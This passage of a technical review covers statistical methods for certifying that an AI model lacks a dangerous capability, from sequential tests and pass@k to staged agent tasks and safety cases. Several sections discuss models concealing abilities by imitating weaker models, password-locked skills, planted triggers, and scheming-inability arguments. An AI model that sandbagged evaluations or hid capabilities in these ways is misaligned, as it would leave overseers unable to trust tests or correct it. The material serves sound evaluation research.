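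Sequential tests let the evaluator check after every trial without this problem. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares the threshold rate $p_0$ with a lower rate $p_1$ that the evaluator would be happy to find. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes, the score is

$$E = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

With $p_0$ at 1 percent and $p_1$ at 0.1 percent, each failure multiplies the score by about 1.009 and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator declares the capability absent if the score reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues explain tests like this as bets. The evaluator starts with one dollar and bets that the model will fail, at odds that would be fair if the true success rate were 1 percent. If that is the true rate, the evaluator can't expect to profit, so the chance of turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20, regardless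 of when the evaluator stops.

In this example, the sequential test clears the model after 332 failures in a row. A single success adds about 254 to the number of failures required. The closest fixed test allows one success in 473 trials and clears a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent about 92 percent of the time. If the model never succeeds, the sequential test uses 30 percent fewer trials than the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

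Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials only so far. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum average number of trials for any valid test that is certain to clear a model that never succeeds, even if the test adapts to earlier results. For a one-step task with a threshold of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, this minimum is about 298 trials, so the fixed test with 299 trials and no successes allowed is already about as short as possible. Its disadvantage is that a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent would fail it 26 percent of the time.

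Zhou and colleagues also worked out what a passed test means when the auditor chooses each input in response to earlier results. Their audits look for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly, but the same logic applies to searching for channels where a model succeeds. Passing shows that this auditor's strategy isn't finding such a group. It supports the conclusion that no such group above a minimum size exists only if the auditor would eventually find one wherever it existed. Some of their tests reached a conclusion after only 20 observations, but 20 failures in a row can't exclude a success rate below 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, so a test that short is of little use for rare capabilities.

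### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell a decision-maker how likely it is that the model is dangerous. A likelihood ratio, whose logarithm gives Kaur's measure of evidence in bits, shows how far to revise an earlier estimate. For $n$ failures, with an unacceptable rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$, it is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

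Multiplying the earlier odds that the model has the unacceptable rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. In Kaur's main examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. For 300 failures, with rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.22. Someone who started with even odds would still be left with an 18 percent chance that the model has the unacceptable rate, even though the upper bound is just under 1 percent. If the acceptable rate were zero, $\Lambda_0$ would be 0.049 and the remaining chance under 5 percent. Because the result depends on both rates, the evaluator has to state them.

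Kaur derives the standard of evidence from the costs of the two possible errors. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the odds of danger before the test. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds of danger after the test are at most $1/L$. The clean result therefore has to satisfy

$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

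If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds start out even, $\tau$ is 0.01. Meeting this standard takes 915 trials without a success when the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. If other evidence had already reduced the odds to 1 in 10, 458 trials would be enough at 1 percent. If the odds start out even, the 300 failures in the 12-channel example would justify release only if a wrong release were no more than about 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

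The formula makes the assumptions explicit, but people will disagree about both inputs. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a low $L$ and a low $O_0$, so someone else should set them, preferably before the test.

Likelihood ratios also show how much a single success matters. If the unacceptable success rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 percent, zero successes in 520 trials multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.77, while one success multiplies them by 1.54, so the one success is stronger evidence. If the rates are instead 1 and 0.5 percent, one success in 520 trials lowers the odds of the unacceptable rate, because a model with that rate would succeed about five times on average.

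### The size of existing tests

Kaur uses the term "false-certification probability" for the chance that a model with a given success rate produces no successes. The table shows these probabilities in percent.

| True success rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
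| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

Even a test of 10,000 trials has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a capability that appears, on average, once in 10,000 trials. The probability that a clean result is wrong also depends on how common models with such a capability are, so a high figure in the table doesn't by itself mean that the result is probably wrong.

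Kaur then compared eight existing test suites with these requirements, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a Chinese version of SafetyBench (2,100). Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent when the true success rate is 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 prompts needed when the rate is 1 in 1,000. Zero successes would support an upper bound on the success rate of 0.57 percent with AdvBench and 0.14 percent with SafetyBench.

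The suites are even less suited to comparing models. If one model had a rate of 1 percent and another had a rate of 0.5 percent, AdvBench would detect the difference 22.6 percent of the time and SafetyBench 59.3 percent. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

These results reflect only the sizes of the suites, because Kaur assumed the same success rates for all of them. The suites also measure different things. Most test for harmful answers, XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Many prompts in such suites are variations on a few templates, so the suites probably provide weaker evidence than their prompt counts suggest.

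Larger suites would help only up to a point. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the practical maximum and calculates that, for success rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, observing zero successes reduces the odds of danger by less than half. At such rates, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing what the evaluator believed about the success rate before the test. Combining the prior with the test results gives the posterior distribution, whose 95th percentile is the 95 percent upper bound. A reader who accepts the prior can say there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below this bound. A confidence bound does not allow this interpretation.

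The usual prior for a success rate is a beta distribution. If the prior is Beta($a$, $b$) and all $n$ trials fail, the posterior is Beta($a$, $b+n$). When $a = 1$, the 95 percent upper bound is about $3/(n+b)$, a version of the rule of three that Browne credits to Jovanovic and Levy (1997). The prior acts like $b$ extra failures. The table shows 95 percent bounds under three priors.

| Prior | Before testing | After 25 failures | After 300 failures |
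|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 10.9% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99.4% | 7.3% | 0.64% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.75% |

The first two priors are standard choices for an evaluator who knows very little, yet after 25 failures their bounds differ by a third. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such conflicts that analysts should base the prior on what they know. It also warns that choosing a vague prior and an upper bound out of caution can backfire when someone uses the result in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three, noting that its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. In the 12-channel example, averaging the 12 separate bounds would give 11.3 percent, but the correct bound on the average is 1.0 percent.

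These arguments are good for an evaluator making a private decision, but weaker when the evaluator has to convince someone else. With the optimistic prior, the bound for a channel is 3.0 percent before any trials, and 25 failures lower it only to 2.4 percent. Almost all the reassurance comes from the prior, which may be the developer's own opinion. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that a Bayesian bound doesn't limit how often the procedure errs for a model with a particular true rate. A regulator who wants such a limit needs the confidence bound. An evaluator who has relevant prior evidence, such as results from a similar model, can report the Bayesian bound as well and show how it changes under a more skeptical prior.

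## Allowing for repeated attempts and multi-step tasks

A success rate below 1 percent per attempt sounds low, but a user can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At 1 percent per attempt, this is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for 300.

A clean test is weak evidence that a user who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did will fail. If a model fails $n$ independent trials of a task, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ further attempts is $1-0.05^{k/n}$. After 300 failures, the bound is 26 percent for 30 further attempts and 95 percent for 300. To lower the bound for 300 attempts to 1 percent, the evaluator would need about 89,400 failures in a row.

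The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the 1 percent is an average over many tasks, the model may always solve one task in 100 and never solve the other 99. Someone with a randomly chosen task would then have a 1 percent chance of success however many times they tried. An average of 1 percent per attempt can therefore mean anything from a 1 to a 95 percent chance of success over 300 attempts, so the evaluator needs to know how the rate varies between tasks.

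### When the user can recognize a success

Repeated attempts, like trying several languages, help only if the user can tell which one worked. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had older models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On real software bugs, where a test program can check each repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250.

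Additional attempts helped much less on mathematics problems without an automatic way to check answers. Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 percent of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4 percent in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose a final answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, accuracy with the method that improved more rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range.

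The effort of checking attempts matters as much as the effort of making them. At a 1 percent success rate, a user needs 100 attempts on average to get one success. Checking them takes under two minutes if a computer can check each one in a second, but about two years if each check requires a week in a laboratory. The accuracy of the checks also matters. At the same success rate, if a user recognizes every success but also accepts 5 percent of the failures, only about one in six accepted answers will be correct.

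### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, usually averaged over a set of problems. The obvious estimate, which substitutes the observed success rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$, is consistently too low, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The formula's curve flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ by chance raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

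The paper gives an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is correct on average. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem succeeded, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, can be estimated from $n$ recorded attempts as the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain a success. For example, if one of ten attempts succeeded, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 percent. Putting the observed 10 percent success rate into the formula $1 - (1 - p)^k$ would give 41 percent.

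The estimator needs at least $k$ recorded attempts. If none of the attempts succeeded, it gives zero for every $k$, so the evaluator should report an upper bound instead.

### Why success over many attempts can follow a power law

On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially. If the model solves a problem half the time, each further attempt halves the chance that it has failed every time so far, and after ten attempts that chance is about 0.1 percent. But when Brown and colleagues averaged over many problems, the improvement was much slower and often followed a power law:

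$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

Once the model solves most problems, the left side is close to the failure rate. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the failure rate by roughly the same factor each time.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from problems with very low success rates. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then

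$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after 100. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and that, under mild conditions, it appears only then. One model they examined, an early Llama 3, improved faster than any power law, because none of the test prompts had a success rate close enough to zero.

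An evaluator who can make only a few attempts per problem might want to predict the success rate over many more. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the usual method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, often works badly and can predict success rates above 100 percent. The fitted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and the power law that the line assumes may hold only for more attempts than the evaluator has made.

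Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta-binomial model to the number of successes on each problem. They also spent more of their attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. On records with 10,000 attempts per problem, their predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

The method works only if some attempts succeed. If all of them fail, the best-fitting beta distribution has all its weight at zero, so the method predicts failure however many attempts the user makes. It also assumes that each attempt is a fresh start, which excludes a user who shows the model an error message and asks it to try again. To cover such a user, the evaluator has to run whole campaigns and count each one as a single trial.

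### Forecasting the most effective query

A service may receive billions of queries, far more than any evaluator can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method based on the fact that some failed queries come much closer to succeeding than others.

1. For each query in the evaluation, estimate its elicitation probability $p$, the probability that one response to it shows the behavior. The evaluator can sample many responses or, if the behavior is a particular sentence, calculate $p$ from the probabilities the model assigns to the words.
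2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate what share $S$ of all queries would score above each one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect that $\log S$ is close to a straight line at the top of the range, so fit $\log S = a\psi + b$.
4. To forecast the best of $n$ queries, extend the line to $S = 1/n$. This gives the score $-(\log n + b)/a$, which the evaluator converts back into a probability.

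For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The best of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400.

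Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries about how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

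Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, though a correct answer could have been worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time. The models had also learned to refuse such requests, so an evaluator forecasting a capability should use a helpful-only model.

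### What breaks the forecast

The forecast can fail because the line bends beyond the tested range, or because the evaluation lacks the kind of query that works best. It is also sensitive to chance, since it depends on only ten scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

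A better formula can't fix the problem if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. If a model succeeds only in Russian and every test query is in English, the ten highest scores all come from English queries, and extending the line through them reveals nothing about Russian. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. However, the models were small, and a certificate would apply only to the retrained model.

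Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries in the evaluation and in later use come from the same distribution. They did not study users who adapt their queries to the model's answers.

The method is also limited for claims of absence because, if every sampled response fails, every estimated elicitation probability is zero and there is no line to fit. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses per query and increased this to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced a success. Importance sampling can measure lower probabilities with fewer samples. The evaluator samples from altered copies of the model that produce the behavior more often, then corrects for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 this way.

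A high forecast is a good reason not to claim that a capability is absent, even if no trial has succeeded yet. A low forecast supports the claim only for queries like those already tested.

### Testing a long task in stages

When a task requires many steps in a row, an agent's chance of finishing it can be too low to measure directly. If the agent passes each of four steps 10 percent of the time, it completes the task about once in 10,000 runs.

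Phuong and colleagues (2024) therefore divided tasks into milestones. They started the agent on each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measured how often it passed. They could then estimate the chance of completing the whole task by multiplying the success rates. In the example, a few dozen runs at each milestone would give a rough estimate, whereas it would take about 10,000 runs of the whole task to see one success.

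Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared these estimates with complete runs on ten tasks in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval for one task when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, and for seven tasks when any correct final answer counted. In the second case, the estimates were consistently too low, and the agents had sometimes reached the answer by skipping or reordering milestones. The steps in the chosen tasks depend heavily on one another, so the error may be larger for tasks that allow more freedom, such as repairing a large program.

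Phuong and colleagues used another method for agents that couldn't pass the milestones. At each step, an expert looked through several possible actions, starting with the one the model considered most likely, and picked the first that seemed useful. Picking the $i$th option multiplied the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even if the expert always picked the first option, the estimate would halve at every step, so an agent that needed no help would have an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024 after ten steps. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task, so it is unsafe to treat a low estimate as evidence that a model lacks a capability.

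### What a failed attempt erases

Phuong and colleagues divided one task, "Implement paper", into four milestones. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at each milestone. Using a Bayesian method with uniform priors, the researchers put the chance that one complete run would succeed below 1 in 2,700. They gave no bound on the chance that a user would succeed at least once over repeated attempts.

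Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed this record to see what it implies about a campaign. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt and show that the risk depends on how much progress a failure erases.

In the simplest case, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it has to pass all $k$ milestones in a row. A successful streak can start at no more than $B-k+1$ places in a campaign of $B$ attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing milestone $i$, the chance of completing the task is at most

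$$(B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k$$

Given the forty failures, this product is at most about 0.00006 at 97.5 percent confidence, a value reached when all four rates are 8.8 percent. For $B = 169$ attempts, the bound on the completion risk is $166 \times 0.00006$, or just under 1 percent, so a risk of at most 1 percent can be certified. A computer-assisted proof extends this certification to 185 attempts.

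If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes in total. The same record then supports certifying a risk of at most 1 percent only up to ten attempts. With 169 attempts, an agent that passes each milestone 8.8 percent of the time would finish more than 99.9 percent of the time.

More testing helps much less if the agent keeps its progress. The table shows how many attempts the testing covers at the same risk and confidence.

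| Failures at each of four milestones | Every failure resets the task | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. If every failure resets the task, the bound depends on the product of four such rates, which falls by a factor of about 16. If the agent keeps its progress, the number of attempts it can safely be allowed only roughly doubles when the rates are halved.

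Many tasks fall between these cases. With ten failures per milestone and one save point halfway through, the general version of the bound covers 20 attempts, much closer to ten than to 169. Users can often save a copy of an agent's files and restart from there, so evaluators should assume that the agent keeps its progress unless they can show that a failure erases it. For example, a failed break-in might erase progress by alerting the defenders.

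The statistical method also affects the result. If every failure resets the task, the record is enough to certify a risk of 1 percent for 166 complete runs from the start. The original Bayesian bound is more cautious, because at its published limit of 1 in 2,700 per run, 166 runs would have a 6 percent chance of at least one success.

All these certificates assume that the agent's success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as from any state it would reach in real use, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this. An agent that reached a milestone on its own might have useful notes that the prepared state lacks, or might have learned from its mistakes. An agent might also find a route that avoids the milestones.

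Multiplying success rates can give the wrong answer even if the measured rates are correct, because a shared cause can make attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose that in 1 percent of campaigns the agent finds an approach that makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails. The agent then has a 1 percent chance of completing a two-milestone task in two attempts, while multiplying the two success rates gives 0.01 percent.

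An evaluator can check part of the assumption by saving the states that agents reach unaided and comparing success rates from those states with success rates from the prepared ones. If a model never passes the first milestone, it won't reach any such states for later milestones, so the evaluator would have to get them from a positive control.

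## Deciding how strong a claim the evidence supports

After the trials, the evaluator has to state a conclusion that other people will act on. The evidence cannot support some conclusions however many trials the model fails, even if the inputs came from a defined population, a positive control showed that the test works, and the trials were independent.

### A small block of inputs that testing misses

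Wu and colleagues proved that testing can show little about a claim that covers every possible input. For example, a program might take a 40-bit number, which can have about 1.1 trillion values, and either succeed or fail. One version always fails, and another succeeds only on a single block of 1,001 consecutive numbers. If the block could be anywhere, a million tests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it, and 274 million tests have at most a one in four chance.

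More generally, let the inputs have $n$ bits, let the evaluator run $T$ tests, and let the block contain $2M+1$ inputs. If

$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}$$

then no way of choosing the tests can reliably estimate the number of successful inputs to within $M$. In the example, $M$ is 500. After nothing but failures, the evaluator has to settle on one estimate, and no estimate is within 500 of both 0 and 1,001. Adapting the tests to earlier results doesn't help, because the earlier results were all failures.

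The program can be very simple, because it only has to compare the number with the start and end of the block. Writing down where the block starts takes 40 bits, yet hundreds of millions of tests can't rule the block out. Wu and colleagues describe a model that is right everywhere except in the block, but the same proof applies to a model that has a dangerous capability only in the block. The proof covers simple logic circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but haven't proved them.

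Real models may be more orderly than this. Wu and colleagues give an example in which order makes testing easy. A parity function checks whether the number of ones among certain digits of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if we know that the model computes some parity function, 20 random tests would fail to detect that it computes the wrong one only about once in a million times.

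Language models have some order of this kind, since the same weights process every input, and a model that can do a task in English can usually do it in Italian. But nobody has shown that a language model's successes must be spread out, and researchers have trained models to show a skill only after a password. An isolated block of successes is therefore unlikely in a model nobody trained to have one, but testing can't exclude it.

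A block that evaluators can't find is also hard for users to find, unless the users know something the evaluators don't. The proof is therefore most worrying when someone might have planted a trigger, or when the model might recognize the right moment to use the skill.

The proof also matters less for claims about rates. With random inputs, the program with the hidden block succeeds about once in a billion tries, so it is true that its success rate is below 1 percent, and 299 failures are enough to support that claim. Such a claim needs no assumption about the model's structure, but it holds only for the population from which the inputs were drawn.

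Kaur shows that without that condition, a model could pass the test and then succeed almost every time after release. This would happen if the model succeeded only on a group of inputs that made up almost none of the test population but nearly all of the requests after release. To say anything about real use, the evaluator therefore has to assume some link between the two populations. Kaur found that prompts within two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real user queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

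### A model that might be holding back

All the calculations so far assume that the model really tried on each trial it failed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that evaluators can't drop this assumption if behavior is their only evidence.

The argument takes as an axiom that a model's reply depends on the input only through what the model perceives of it, so a model gives the same reply to two inputs it can't tell apart. Similarly, someone who can't distinguish red from green will make mistakes when sorting red and green cards, however hard they try, but someone who sees both colors can either sort the cards correctly or make exactly the mistakes a color-blind person would make.

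In symbols, a model's behavior is $\beta = E \circ P$, where $P$ turns an input into a percept and $E$ turns the percept into a reply. Suppose model B can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model C can. There is then a function $h$ that converts B's percepts into C's by discarding the extra detail. If B replies with

$$E_C(h(P_B(s)))$$

to each input $s$, it behaves exactly as C does. No evaluator who sees only the replies can distinguish the two models, however sharp the evaluator is or however hard the questions are. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavior alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating, which here means doing as well as it can.

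Mahran also shows that a detector that treats poor performance as a sign of concealment can flag the wrong model. In one example, a grader looks only at the final digit of a worked solution and asks the model to return something with the same digit. The detector would clear a model that hides its ability to judge the reasoning, because that model passes every time, and would flag an honest model that fails because it misreads 8 as 3.

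The result shows that perfect imitation is possible in principle, but not that any model would attempt it or could work out what a weaker model would say. It covers only a fixed model that carries no memory between tests, and it assumes that the model either can or can't tell two inputs apart, when real perception comes in degrees. It also concerns only telling inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other but can't do anything useful with them.

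Evaluators can therefore keep using behavioral tests, but they have to state the assumption that the model is cooperating and support it with something other than more failed trials. The assumption needs little support for a small model that shows no sign of recognizing tests, but much more for the strongest models of late 2026, which often identify a prompt as a possible test.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on cooperation

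Mahran's result doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model. In the auditing game with password-locked models, training on one correct answer was enough to undo the imitation. An evaluator who fine-tunes the model no longer has to assume that it cooperates, but must assume that training would break any concealment.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways that assumption could fail. The fine-tuning examples might teach a method that doesn't suit the model, even though the model could do the task another way. The training might not carry over to new tasks. A hostile state might have better examples than the evaluator, such as a private database of software flaws, and elicit more capability from the same model. Fine-tuning is still the most useful addition to a behavioral test, especially alongside a positive control.

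Evidence from inside the model is one-sided in the same way as behavioral evidence. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but Mahran points out that the model may still distinguish inputs with the same reading in a way the probe misses. A negative result would prove absence only if the probe preserved all the information it read, and practical probes usually preserve only a small part.

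Sources that the model can't influence are more promising. Mahran proves that a model controlling one source of information can hide only what all the other sources miss, as long as the evaluator checks them against each other. For example, an independent log might show that an agent opened a file it said it couldn't find. Asking the agent to explain its reasoning adds much less, because the agent also writes the explanation.

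Records of the training data don't depend on the model's cooperation either. If a developer can show that the data contained nothing about a particular unpublished method, the model probably can't recall it. Such records are weaker evidence about skills, because a model can combine ordinary chemistry or programming into something that nobody wrote down. A search of the data can also miss material in another language or in unusual wording.

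### The precedent from software reliability

Engineers had a similar argument decades ago about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. The figure most often quoted for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

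Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a very low failure rate by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

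Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because testing tends to find the common faults first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence would help, but not enough to demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the reliability levels that engineers could justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

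There are two exceptions, both relevant to AI. One is software with very few possible inputs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could test, within a day, all of the about 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no settings. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

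The other exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take only 16 days. AI evaluators can also test faster by running many copies of the model at once. If one attempt takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies could make three million attempts in a little over eight hours. If all of them failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be one in a million.

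Making the attempts is often the easy part. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether each answer is right can take longer than producing it. The evaluator would also need a very large supply of independent tasks. If anything, the aircraft software precedent is too optimistic for claims about determined users, because aircraft software has a specification and a fairly predictable environment, while people who misuse an AI model can change what they send it.

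### Inability arguments in safety cases

A test result usually becomes one part of a safety case. In an inability argument, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer claims that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans and colleagues worked out such an argument for computer security:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, from either familiar or new kinds of attack.
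2. For familiar attacks, the developer picks the easiest scenarios that would still be harmful. In one, the system makes a non-expert as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. The developer replaces the scenario with tasks that evaluators can score, such as exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a computer.
4. The system's scores stay below the level that an apprentice would reach.

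Each step also needs a supporting claim: that the scenarios are the easiest, that failing the exercises implies failing at real attacks, and that the evaluators brought out the system's full ability. Leaving a language or format untested would undermine the last claim. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those.

Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training until no failures seem accidental and further effort brings little gain. This stopping rule is sensible, but it depends on what the evaluators think to try. If nobody thinks of program code with Russian comments, the gains will level off even though that input was never tested. Goemans and colleagues accept that they can't say how many test set-ups are enough, and call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for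 such arguments.

Small doubts about each part of an argument also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of this template with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95. A 95 percent upper bound from a capability test therefore does not make the whole argument 95 percent certain, even if the model cooperated.

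In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show such stealth on the company's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

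The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment. Proving that a model lacks a capability is useful only if the harm depends on that capability.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) moves further from inability arguments by reworking the Google DeepMind case to rely mainly on oversight and other safeguards. It concludes that many of the objections would defeat an argument based on inability alone, and that there are strong reasons to remove the inability part. Removing it would be a mistake where the main worry is theft of the weights, since a thief can disable the safeguards. Treating inability as supporting evidence is more reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

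### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. For an existing model, they name three assumptions: that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that a model that can't do the test tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Developers who use the results to predict that future models will be safe also have to assume, for example, that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act.

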